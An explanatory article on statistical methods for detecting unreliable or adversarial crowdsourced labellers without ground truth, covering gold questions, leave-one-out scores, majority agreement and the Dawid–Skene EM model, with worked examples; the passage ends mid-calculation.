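# Detecting adversarial or unreliable labellers in crowdsourced training data without ground truth

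## Labels from many people when nobody knows the right answers

Crowdsourced labelling means paying many people, often strangers who work online, to sort data into categories so that a computer program can learn from the result. These people are called labellers, and each thing they label is an item, such as a photograph, a comment, a passage from a medical record, or a pair of chatbot answers from which they pick the better one. A program that has learned from enough of these labels is called a classifier and can label new items by itself. Some labellers guess, copy, misunderstand the instructions or answer wrongly on purpose, and the classifier learns from their bad labels along with the good ones.

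Adversarial or unreliable labellers would be fairly easy to find with an answer key, but usually there isn't one. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that a team with the correct label for every item would not need labellers. The correct label, or ground truth, may be too expensive to obtain. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) considers software meant to tell whether a suspicious region on a medical scan is cancerous. Only a biopsy can settle this, and biopsies are expensive, invasive, potentially dangerous and sometimes inconclusive. Developers therefore often train such software on the opinions of several radiologists, who range from novices to leading experts and disagree a good deal.

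Some items have a correct label that takes an expert to establish. Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, used 1,057 passages from medical records. Non-experts had judged from the passages whether the patient had atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and experts supplied the correct answers for checking. The researchers also used 75 mammograms that three doctors had read independently, with biopsy results that neither the doctors nor the algorithm saw. Other items, such as two polite and competent answers to the same question, may have no single correct label.

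You can't tell from a single label whether it is right, so whoever commissions the work commonly sends each item to several people. This averages out some of the mistakes and makes it possible to compare the labellers. The invented table below shows the labels from five people, A to E, who read eight passages and answered 1 for "the patient has the disorder" and 0 for "the patient does not". The last column gives the correct answers, which would be missing in practice.

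| Passage | A | B | C | D | E | Majority vote | True label (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest way to get one label per item from such a table is majority vote, which takes the label that most people gave. With labels of 0 and 1, the majority label is 1 when the row's average is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. A tie needs another judge or a coin flip. Here the vote is right on six passages and wrong on passages 3 and 7, which makes it less accurate than either labeller A or labeller C alone.

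Raykar and colleagues explain that majority vote treats all labellers as equally good, so several novices who make the same mistake will outvote one expert. Agreement with the majority is therefore a poor measure of a labeller's reliability. Labeller C is right on seven of the eight passages but matches the majority on only five, as often as D, who answered 0 every time and may not have read the passages. Labeller B matches the majority on all eight and is right on six. Harvey and colleagues point out that people can agree because they have all misread the instructions in the same way.

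### Kinds of labeller

Labellers A, B and C are honest but noisy, meaning they do the task and sometimes get it wrong. D is a constant labeller, who gives the same answer to nearly every item. Constant labels carry no information about any particular item, but they can still often be correct. If nine in ten patients don't have the disorder and D nearly always answers "no disorder", D is right about nine times in ten.

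E is an inverting labeller, wrong more often than right. When a question has two possible answers, such labels are useful if someone notices the pattern and reverses them. E's reversed labels are right on seven of the eight passages, and a majority vote over the corrected table gets all eight right. Reversing or reweighting cannot extract anything from a random labeller, who tosses a coin for each passage, because the coin comes up 1 equally often for the sick and the healthy.

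Colluding labellers give labels that depend on one another. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), an overview of the field, describes colluding adversaries as people who cooperate to degrade the system. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulates a simple form of collusion by drawing a label at random and having every colluder give it. Each colluder's labels are no more informative than random guesses, but three colluders among five labellers decide every majority vote.

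Some labellers paste the passage into a chatbot and submit its answer. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) treats this as low-effort cheating and tries to measure what a person's labels add beyond a language model's. The copied labels may well be accurate, but ten people who copy from one model supply only one independent opinion. Even a sensible answer from a model is the wrong data when the purpose is to learn what people prefer.

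All of these describe behaviour rather than intention. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found conflicting definitions of a spammer. Some researchers require intention and expect repeated patterns, while others expect random labels from people who never read the items. Both fit a broad definition of a spammer as a labeller who answers without doing the task, whereas an adversary gives wrong labels on purpose. The table cannot show whether wrong labels are deliberate, so E may be a saboteur or a careful reader who thought that 1 meant "healthy".

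Why a label is bad hardly matters to a program that only needs to correct it, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to dismiss someone or withhold pay. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad labels. Two of them, ambiguous instructions and items with too little information for anyone to answer, have nothing to do with the labeller's conduct. The third is subjectivity, where the answer depends on the labeller's own values. The other two are error, where the labeller fails to follow the instructions, and identity, where the wrong sort of labeller does the work, such as a machine in place of a person. They cite research showing that managers often treat all disagreement as error and refuse to pay large numbers of people, which is unfair and does not make an ambiguous task any clearer.

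Deliberate bad labelling happens in the training of current AI systems. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September 2026 article for the news site 404 Media, that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One showed what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told the site that it removes anyone it confirms has done this. Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, described choosing between outputs at random, without looking, or picking the worst one on purpose.

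These accounts are anonymous and give no rate; one contractor spoke of "tons" of people caught in a group of thousands. Two studies give figures for written answers, a related kind of work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 people in the summer of 2025. They suspected language-model use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and in over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, but could not confirm individual cases. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked researchers about their own projects, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowds reported seeing answers from language models. Clicking one of two buttons is less work than writing a paragraph, so labellers may be less tempted to copy, but copied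 clicks are also harder to detect than copied text.

Suppose the saboteur compares two outputs at a time and can always tell which is worse. They deliberately pick the worse one half the time and toss a coin otherwise. The labels are then right in 25% of cases, and reversing them makes them right in 75%. Consistent sabotage would be easier to undo, because reversing the labels would make them all right.

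### Gold questions

The usual defence is to slip in some items, called gold questions, whose correct label is already known. A labeller who fails too many of them loses the job or the bonus. Unlike any comparison between labellers, gold questions work even when each item goes to a single person.

Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, used gold questions to check crowd workers who rated machine translations, a task where the right ratings were unknown. Gold questions made up 10% of the items. Half showed a correct translation, and the other half showed a correct translation of a different sentence, which looks fine at a glance. After reviewing the results, the researchers removed 5 of 88 labellers. Although that is a small number, they had earlier found that a few such people could complete up to half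 of all the tasks. Some had answered correctly at first and arbitrarily later, so they would have passed a test given only at the start.

Judging one labeller safely takes a fair number of gold questions. In simulations that Khashabi and colleagues modelled on this exercise, some versions of their detector made no false accusations after one to four gold questions, but they caught only 12% to 32% of the bad labellers. After fifteen or more questions, the same versions caught at least 87%. Someone has to establish the answer to each gold question first, and paying labellers to answer it provides no new information about the item.

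Gold questions are harder to choose for preference data, in which people say which of two chatbot answers is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out two requirements. The correct answer must be certain, since otherwise a failure may be an honest difference of taste. The question must also look like the ordinary items, or people will recognise it and take care only there. It is hard to meet both requirements because many ordinary pairs have no certain answer. They therefore use a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, to select the pairs on which it is most confident. On most of six datasets, its predictions for the most confident tenth of pairs matched the human choice more than 90% of the time. Because these questions are easy by design, they can expose someone who is not reading but reveal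 little about how well someone judges close calls.

Liu and colleagues then tried the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of answers for safety, including two gold pairs. For half the participants, the gold pairs looked like all the others; for the rest, they included an explicit instruction to choose a particular response. With the disguised questions, people who passed both were right on 92.2% of the remaining pairs, against 81.1% for people who failed at least one. With the explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated people better, but the groups were small and the gap was only about four percentage points wider. I find it more striking that people who failed at least one disguised question were still right on about four in five of the remaining pairs.

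Failing or passing a gold question is weak evidence about whether someone is a spammer. People who fail one are still right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for someone guessing at random. Someone guessing at random also has a 25% chance of getting two gold questions right.

More gold questions help, but less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because labellers adjust their effort to the test. If effort were fixed, the role of luck in who earns the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, *n*. But a labeller who understands the scheme can ease off until their expected score is near the pass mark, where luck still affects the result. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), even under the best contract. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 reduces that quantity by a factor of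 about 2.4. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

Two further weaknesses have no such remedy. First, gold questions that do not represent the ordinary items miss problems with the kinds of items they leave out, as people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had found. Second, a labeller who copies from a language model will tend to pass. Xu and Malkin note that these models handle typical attention checks and comprehension questions, arguably better than people do. Honest people also sometimes fail such checks for innocent reasons.

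### What the labellers' agreement can reveal

Without gold questions, the only evidence is the labels themselves. Subramanian and colleagues, for instance, score each labeller by how hard their labels are to predict from everyone else's. Most methods of this sort assume conditional independence, meaning that labellers err independently of one another given the true label.

The words "given the true label" are essential. A's labels and B's labels are obviously related, since both tend to answer 1 when the patient has the disorder. The assumption is that the truth is the only thing that relates them. Once it is fixed, learning that A got a passage wrong makes it no more likely that B did. In symbols, with *z* for the true label and *y* for the labels that A and B gave,

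P(*y*<sub>A</sub>, *y*<sub>B</sub> | *z*) = P(*y*<sub>A</sub> | *z*) × P(*y*<sub>B</sub> | *z*).

If labellers err independently, any agreement beyond chance must come from the truth, so it is evidence about the truth. Suppose three labellers are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4% of items, because that is how often at least two of them err together. If two of the three copy from the same source, they always outvote the third, and the error rate rises back to 20%. In the table of labels, the two copiers would agree perfectly and the third labeller would often disagree with them.

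The assumption is only approximately true, even among honest people. Raykar and colleagues rely on it but concede that it is not true in general, because nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer and so their successes cluster on the easy cases. Errors can also cluster on hard cases. A badly written record would be enough to explain why A and B both got passage 7 wrong.

Collusion breaks the assumption that labellers make mistakes independently, and a shared language model can break it even when nobody colludes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowd workers suggestions from language models on subjective tasks, in an experiment with 410 labellers and over 7,000 labels. The workers weren't cheating by using the suggestions, but they strongly tended to adopt them, enough to change the overall distribution of labels. They also reported more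 confidence in their work. Labellers who follow the same suggestions will repeat the same mistakes, and a method that treats agreement as a sign of reliability will rate them as more reliable for it.

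## Scoring a labeller by how well the others predict their labels

If labellers err independently, a careful labeller's answers can still be partly predicted from the others' labels, but those of someone who answers at random cannot. Subramanian and colleagues score each person by calculating how probable their label for each item was, given the item and everyone else's labels for it, and then combining these probabilities across items. A high score means that the person's labels are hard to predict.

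The same score had appeared in a longer paper by largely the same researchers, *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2013), which called it a spammer score. The 2016 paper renamed it an adversarial score. "Leave-one-out score" is a less misleading name, since the most consistent adversaries get low scores.

### Calculating the score

Let *z* be the true label of an item, *x* its measurable features (for a mammogram, numbers describing the shape of a suspicious region) and *y*<sub>k</sub> the label from labeller *k*. By the definition of conditional probability,

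P(*y*<sub>k</sub> | others, *x*) = P(*y*<sub>k</sub> and others | *x*) / P(others | *x*),

where "others" stands for the labels that everyone except *k* gave the item.

Nobody knows the true label, so both halves of the fraction have to allow for each value it might have. For each value, you multiply its probability by the probability that each labeller would respond to it as they did, and then add up the results. Multiplying in this way is legitimate only if labellers err independently given the true label. The fraction becomes

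P(*y*<sub>k</sub> | others, *x*) = [Σ<sub>z</sub> P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y*<sub>k</sub> | *z*, *x*) × Π<sub>t≠k</sub> P(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *z*, *x*)] / [Σ<sub>z</sub> P(*z* | *x*) × Π<sub>t≠k</sub> P(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *z*, *x*)].

Here Σ adds over the possible true labels and Π multiplies over the other labellers. P(*z* | *x*) is a classifier's estimate from the features alone, and the remaining terms depend on how accurate each labeller is. Expectation-maximisation estimates all these terms without an answer key by alternating between estimating the true labels and estimating the labellers' accuracies.

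Suppose that half of all items have the true label 1, that the features are uninformative, and that three labellers are each right 80% of the time. The probability that the two labellers other than *k* both answer 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the true label is 1 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is 0, which averages to 0.34. The probability that all three answer 1 is 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.26. So when the two others answer 1, labeller *k* also answers 1 with probability 0.26/0.34, or about 0.76, and answers 0 with probability about 0.24. When the two others disagree, their labels cancel out and either answer from *k* has a probability of 0.5.

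The last step takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and adds over the items *i*:

*S*<sub>k</sub> = −Σ<sub>i</sub> ln P(*y*<sub>ik</sub> | others<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>i</sub>).

A label with a probability of 0.76 adds 0.27 to the score, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.24 adds 1.45. Because the score is a sum, a person who labels 200 items will get about twice the score of an equally good person who labels 100. The labellers compared in the published experiments had all labelled the same items, but crowd workers seldom do, so comparing them requires an average score per item.

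### Random and inverting labellers

The table extends the example to 100 items. The two other labellers are still right 80% of the time, and each row shows a different possible labeller *k*. In the third column, the model has learned *k*'s true accuracy. In the fourth, the model wrongly treats *k* as 80% accurate, like the other two.

| Accuracy of labeller *k* | Agreement with each of the others | Expected score, accuracy learned | Expected score, 80% assumed |
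|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 37 | 45 |
| 80% | 68% | 59 | 59 |
| 60% | 56% | 68 | 73 |
| 50% (random) | 50% | 69 | 80 |
| 20% (inverting) | 32% | 59 | 102 |
| 0% (always inverting) | 20% | 37 | 116 |

When the model learns each labeller's accuracy, the random labeller has the highest (worst) score, and the labeller who is wrong 80% of the time scores the same as the one who is right 80% of the time. Once the model has learned that someone is usually wrong, it predicts the opposite of what the others' labels suggest, and that prediction is usually correct. A labeller who reverses every answer therefore gets a better score than an honest one who makes mistakes, because the reversed answers are easier to predict.

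When everyone is assumed to be 80% accurate, the score amounts to a count of disagreements. Each time labeller *k* contradicts two people who agree, the score rises by 1.18 more than if *k* had agreed with them. The inverting labeller now has the worst score. So a score based on raw disagreement detects labellers whose labels are informative but inverted, as well as the uninformative labellers that a learned score detects.

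Which is better depends on what happens to the labels afterwards. A program that can reverse an inverter's labels loses little by keeping that person, but an inverter harms a majority vote more than a random labeller does. Someone who wants to find both kinds can check the accuracy the model has already estimated for each labeller alongside the score. An estimate of 20% identifies an inverter if most other labellers are right more often than wrong. Without that assumption, reversing every true label and every accuracy produces a model that fits the data equally well.

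The gap between good and random labellers is only 10 points, and over 100 items, chance alone moves an 80%-accurate labeller's score by about 4 points in either direction. A labeller who is right 60% of the time scores only about one point higher than one who guesses at random. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that uniformly unreliable labellers can be confused with spammers. Adding more good labellers helps somewhat, because together they identify the true labels more reliably. But even if the true labels were known, an 80%-accurate labeller would score about 50 on average, since nobody can predict which items that person will get wrong.

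Constant labellers, who always give the same answer, are a different problem because they are predictable without being informative. When nine in ten patients don't have the disorder, someone who always answers "no disorder" is right 90% of the time. If two other labellers are right 80% of the time, the constant labeller's expected score over 100 passages is about 22, compared with about 54 for an honest labeller who is right 80% of the time. Anyone using the score therefore needs a separate check for constant labellers.

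### Accuracy that depends on the item

The example gave each labeller a single accuracy for all items. In practice, radiologists find blurry images harder than sharp ones, and blur affects some of them more than others. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, introduced a model in which accuracy depends on the item as well as the person, and the leave-one-out score builds on it. In the version used for two-way labels, the probability that labeller *t* is right about an item with features *x* is

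η<sub>t</sub>(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*<sub>t</sub> · *x* + γ<sub>t</sub>))).

The vector *w*<sub>t</sub> holds one weight for each feature, and γ<sub>t</sub> raises or lowers the labeller's accuracy on all items. The rest of the formula converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the only feature is image sharpness, from 0 to 1. A radiologist with a weight of 2 and a γ of 0 is right 50% of the time on the blurriest images and 88% of the time on the sharpest. A colleague with a weight of 0 and a γ of 1.39 is right 80% of the time, whatever the sharpness.

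These accuracies determine how much each label counts as evidence. Yan and colleagues show that the log odds in favour of label 1 equal the classifier's own log odds, plus a weight for each labeller who answered 1, minus a weight for each who answered 0. The weight is ln(η/(1 − η)), where η is the labeller's accuracy. An accuracy of 80% gives a weight of 1.39, and an accuracy of 50% gives zero. An accuracy of 20% gives −1.39, so this labeller's 1 counts as evidence for 0. When the two radiologists disagree about a very blurry image, only the colleague's label counts. On a very sharp image, the first radiologist's label counts for more.

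Letting accuracy depend on the item also makes the score fairer to specialists. If the model assumes a single accuracy of 80%, contradicting two colleagues who agree adds 1.45 to a radiologist's score. If it has learned that the radiologist can only guess at blurry images, either answer on such an image adds 0.69. An average sharp image would still add less than that, so someone who receives mostly blurry images will look less reliable than an equally skilled colleague with easier ones. Assigning items at random reduces this problem.

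It is less certain how much real labellers vary in this way. In the 2013 paper, Yan and colleagues simulated five labellers for each of four public datasets. Each labeller was always right about one group of similar items and wrong 35% of the time about the rest. Classifiers trained with the item-dependent model reached an AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive item above a random negative one) between 0.83 and 0.93, clearly ahead of classifiers trained on majority votes. The test favoured the model because the simulated labellers had the kind of uneven expertise it describes.

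They then used 220 heart ultrasound cases that five cardiologists had labelled. The model picked the most reliable cardiologist for each case, and a classifier trained on the chosen labels did better than one trained on labels from a randomly chosen cardiologist. No independent diagnosis existed for these cases, so the researchers treated the majority vote of the same five cardiologists as the truth. A method that learned to pick whoever agreed with the majority would also have done well.

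The mammograms are a stronger test because biopsies had established the diagnosis in each case. After training on 40% of the 75 cases, the model outperformed all three doctors and the classifiers trained on their majority vote. But that left only 45 test cases, a small number for comparing methods.

The extra flexibility also requires more data. With the 8 features of the mammograms, the model has to estimate 9 numbers for each doctor. The medical-record passages have 323 features, so the model has to estimate 324 numbers for each labeller from at most 1,057 labels. A crowd worker who stops after 20 items provides far too few labels for this, so a single accuracy may be all that the model can estimate for short-term workers.

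### Detecting simulated adversaries

Subramanian and colleagues tested the score by adding simulated labellers to the real ones in the two medical datasets. Each simulated labeller started with the correct label for an item and reversed it with a fixed probability, the flip rate. A flip rate of 0 gives a perfect labeller, 0.5 gives a random one, and 1 gives one that is always wrong.

The researchers first added a simulated fourth labeller, with a flip rate of 0.4, to the three doctors who read the mammograms. The model generally gave this labeller's answers lower probabilities than the doctors'. The researchers then removed the simulated labeller and reversed 40% of the first doctor's labels at random. The probabilities of that doctor's labels fell noticeably. The second test is more convincing because it compares the same person's labels on the same images before and after the reversal.

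In the main experiments, the researchers added one, three or nine adversaries and varied the flip rate. The original labellers' scores stayed fairly constant. The adversaries' scores peaked at a flip rate of 0.5 and fell symmetrically on either side, as expected from the worked example. The researchers found the same pattern in three datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of benchmark data. These contained 506 records about housing, 351 about the ionosphere and 214 about glass. None of these datasets had labels from several people, so the researchers simulated the honest labellers too.

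The stable scores are reassuring because they show that even nine random adversaries did not make the three doctors look unreliable. When people label at random, the model can learn to give their labels no weight and predict each doctor's labels from those of the other two.

This scoring can miss adversaries who consistently reverse the correct answer. If nine labellers reverse every correct answer, they all agree with one another, and the three doctors mostly contradict them. The model can fit this pattern by treating the nine as accurate and the doctors as inverters. The doctors' labels remain predictable, so their scores barely change, even though the model now infers the opposite of the truth. A stable score therefore doesn't show that the model has identified the honest labellers. The classifier trained on these labels did perform worse when a large share of labellers consistently reversed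 the truth. The 2013 paper states that the method cannot accurately distinguish a consistently good labeller from one who consistently gives the opposite answer.

The tests used several simplifying assumptions. The simulated adversaries flipped labels independently of one another, as the model requires, and Yan and colleagues explicitly excluded collusion. Each adversary also had the same flip rate for every item, so the researchers never tested the method on someone who labels most items carefully but sabotages one particular kind. An item-dependent model ought to be most useful in that case. The probability for each item could help identify such a labeller, but the researchers tested only the total.

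The 2016 paper is also short and presents its results mostly as plotted curves, which show that random labellers tend to score higher than good ones. It doesn't propose a cut-off score or report how many adversaries a cut-off would catch and how many honest people it would wrongly flag. Someone deciding whether to withhold a worker's pay would also need those error rates.

### Agreement with the majority of the others

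A much simpler score, which needs no model, is how often a labeller matches the majority of the others. *Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) used it on posts and comments from a Reddit forum about Britain's departure from the European Union. Eight Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled each post or comment as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither.

The researchers had hired only workers with an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks, but agreement in the first two full batches, of 1,000 submissions each, was well below what they expected from smaller trials. They inspected the work and found several prolific workers who appeared to be answering without reading, either at random or with a fixed strategy. They explain that high approval ratings offer little protection because many clients hesitate to reject bad work, fearing that workers will retaliate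 with bad reviews.

For each worker, they calculated the proportion of labels that matched the majority label of the seven other workers. They flagged anyone below 0.25, removed that person's labels and had the affected submissions labelled again. For later batches, they admitted only workers who had given at least 20 labels and matched the majority on at least half of them.

The cut-off of 0.25 is below the agreement rate expected from random labelling. Someone who picks one of three labels at random will match the majority a third of the time, whatever the majority chooses, so most random labellers with a long record would pass. The cut-off catches people who disagree with the majority more often than chance, such as someone who always answers "pro-Brexit", a label that applies to only 4.5% of the final dataset. Someone who always answered "neither" without reading anything would probably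 pass both tests, since 77.9% of the final dataset has that label.

The later requirement of 0.5 excludes most random labellers, although one with exactly 20 labels would still have about a 9% chance of passing. A rule about repetition works better for catching someone who always answers "neither". *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), a study of computer-generated images of people wearing clothes, excluded both labellers who gave the same response on more than 80% of tasks and those who disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time. A repetition rule can penalise honest people when one answer is correct nearly every time.

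### Why higher agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

Rizoiu and colleagues report that agreement, the proportion of labels that match the majority label, rose from 0.746 to 0.866 in the first affected batch and from 0.710 to 0.908 in the second. These figures exclude submissions on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed. Over all submissions, agreement started lower and rose less, from 0.671 to 0.757 in the first batch and from 0.597 to 0.716 in the second.

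The share of submissions that failed the five-out-of-eight test also grew, from 27.5% to 34.3% in the first batch and from 56.7% to 67.5% in the second, so the figure of 0.908 describes less than a third of the second batch. This increase is odd, because overall agreement also rose. The figures may come from before the replacement labels arrived, when some submissions would have had fewer than eight labels and five matching ones would have been harder to reach. In the main text, the researchers describe the submissions as labelled again, but in a note to the detailed results they mention only recalculating the scores after removing the flagged workers' labels.

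Some increase was inevitable, because removing the labellers who disagree most with the majority raises the average agreement with the majority. This is true whether those labellers were spammers or the only people who understood the task.

Suppose five people label 100 comments, of which 20 are sarcastic. Everyone labels the 80 plain comments correctly, but three people take the sarcastic ones literally and two understand them. The majority vote is then right on 80 comments, and 92% of all labels match it. Removing the two people who disagree with the majority raises agreement to 100%, but the majority vote is still right on only 80 comments, and the dataset no longer contains any correct labels for the sarcastic ones.

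The example is plausible for political arguments. Rizoiu and colleagues found that Reddit users routinely quote their opponents' slogans to mock them, which confused the researchers' own classifier. Their cut-off of 0.25 would have kept the two perceptive readers, who match the majority on 80% of the comments, but a stricter cut-off would be more likely to remove such readers. The researchers' inspection of the prolific workers is better evidence that they removed actual spammers than the increase in agreement afterwards is.

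Low agreement also doesn't imply that the final labels are bad. If seven independent labellers are each right 80% of the time on two-way labels, any two of them will agree on only 68% of items, but the majority vote will be right on about 97%. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, conclude that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient to ensure a high-quality collection of labels. In their case study on the meanings of words in context, they fitted a probabilistic model to crowd workers' labels, which gave them a measure of certainty for each final label. Collecting the labels cost less than half as much as using trained annotators.

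Raw agreement is especially inflated when one label is very common, because people will often agree by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews measures that correct for this. One of them, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Labellers who all answered "neither" most of the time without reading would have high raw agreement but an alpha near 0.

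Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of selection. In the clothing study, average alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550 after two rounds of filtering. The first round, which also used five gold questions, removed 58% of the labels. The second discarded whole questionnaires on which alpha was 0.4 or lower. Discarding low values raises the average even if the remaining labels don't change.

Alpha also cannot detect a mistake that all the labellers make. *Beyond Agreement* (2025), which discusses labels for educational data, describes research that compared individual labellers with experts instead of with one another. High agreement sometimes hid superficial judgments, particularly when the labellers shared a bias or lacked knowledge of the subject.

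## Estimating each labeller's error rates without the true labels

The leave-one-out score misses labellers who always give the same answer or always reverse the true label, but you could identify them from their error rates. If you had the true labels, you could calculate those rates by counting each labeller's errors.

The standard method for estimating labellers' error rates without the true labels comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often different observers make mistakes when compiling a patient's record if nobody knows the patient's true response. In their example, five anaesthetists had graded 45 patients on a scale from 1 to 4. Their method still serves as a baseline for new ones.

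### The Dawid–Skene model

The model uses class frequencies and a confusion matrix for each labeller. The class frequency *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of items whose true label is *c*. A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true label and one column for each label the person might give. The entry *M*<sub>j</sub>(*c*, *l*) is the probability that labeller *j* answers *l* when the true label is *c*, so each row adds up to 1.

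With two possible labels, each labeller's matrix has two free numbers: sensitivity, the probability of answering 1 when the true label is 1, and specificity, the probability of answering 0 when the true label is 0. With *K* possible labels, the matrix has *K*(*K* − 1) free numbers, or 90 for a ten-way question.

Like the leave-one-out score, the model assumes that labellers err independently given the true label. The probability of all the labels in the dataset, called the likelihood, is then

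*L* = Π<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub> × Π<sub>j</sub> *M*<sub>j</sub>(*c*, *y*<sub>ij</sub>),

where *y*<sub>ij</sub> is the label that person *j* gave item *i*. For each item, you take every label that might be true, work out how probable the observed answers would be in that case, and weight the result by how common that label is. Fitting the model means finding the frequencies and matrices that make *L* as large as possible.

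No formula gives the error rates directly, because the problem is circular. You could count each person's errors if you knew the true labels, and you could work out the true labels if you knew the error rates. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a rough guess at the true labels and alternates between the two calculations. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues, 2026) gives both calculations and uses the model to combine labels from AI systems.

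The E-step estimates the true labels. The probability that item *i* truly belongs to class *c* is

*w*<sub>i</sub>(*c*) = *p*<sub>c</sub> × Π<sub>j</sub> *M*<sub>j</sub>(*c*, *y*<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>d</sub> [*p*<sub>d</sub> × Π<sub>j</sub> *M*<sub>j</sub>(*d*, *y*<sub>ij</sub>)].

The M-step estimates the error rates by counting, except that each item counts towards each class in proportion to its probability:

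*M*<sub>j</sub>(*c*, *l*) = (sum of *w*<sub>i</sub>(*c*) over items that *j* labelled *l*) / (sum of *w*<sub>i</sub>(*c*) over all items that *j* labelled).

The new class frequency *p*<sub>c</sub> is the average of *w*<sub>i</sub>(*c*) over all items. The two steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising. No round can lower the likelihood, which is why Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". The procedure can still stop at a local maximum that is not the best solution overall.

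### One round by hand

Here are eight new invented passages, four from patients with the disorder and four from patients without it. Three honest labellers each make one mistake. A fourth labeller chooses every label by tossing a coin, and a fifth gives the wrong label on every passage except passage 5.

| Passage | Honest 1 | Honest 2 | Honest 3 | Random | Inverting | Share answering 1 | Probability of 1 after one round | True label (hidden) |
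|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |

Majority vote gets passage 4 wrong, because one honest mistake, one coin toss and one reversed answer outvote two correct labels.

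The starting guess for each passage is the share of people who answered 1. These shares add up to 3.6 across the eight passages, so the passages count as 3.6 sick patients and 4.4 healthy ones. The estimated frequency of the disorder is therefore 3.6/8, or 45%.

The M-step then estimates each labeller's error rates from these shares. Honest 1 answered 1 on passages 1, 3 and 4, whose shares add up to 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8, so its estimated sensitivity is 1.8/3.6 = 0.50. The same three passages count as 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 passages whose true label is 0, so Honest 1 wrongly answers 1 on such a passage with probability 1.2/4.4 = 0.27, and its specificity is 0.73. The inverting labeller answered 1 on passages 6, 7 and 8, which gives a sensitivity of 1.0/3.6 = 0.28 and a specificity of 0.55.

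The E-step then revises the guess about each passage. For passage 4, the odds of disorder before looking at any label are 3.6/4.4 = 0.82. Each label multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probability for a sick patient to its probability for a healthy one:

- Honest 1 answered 1: 0.50/0.27 = 1.83
- Honest 2 answered 0: 0.44/0.77 = 0.58
- Honest 3 answered 1: 0.78/0.50 = 1.56
- Random answered 0: 0.44/0.55 = 0.81
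- Inverting answered 0: 0.72/0.55 = 1.32

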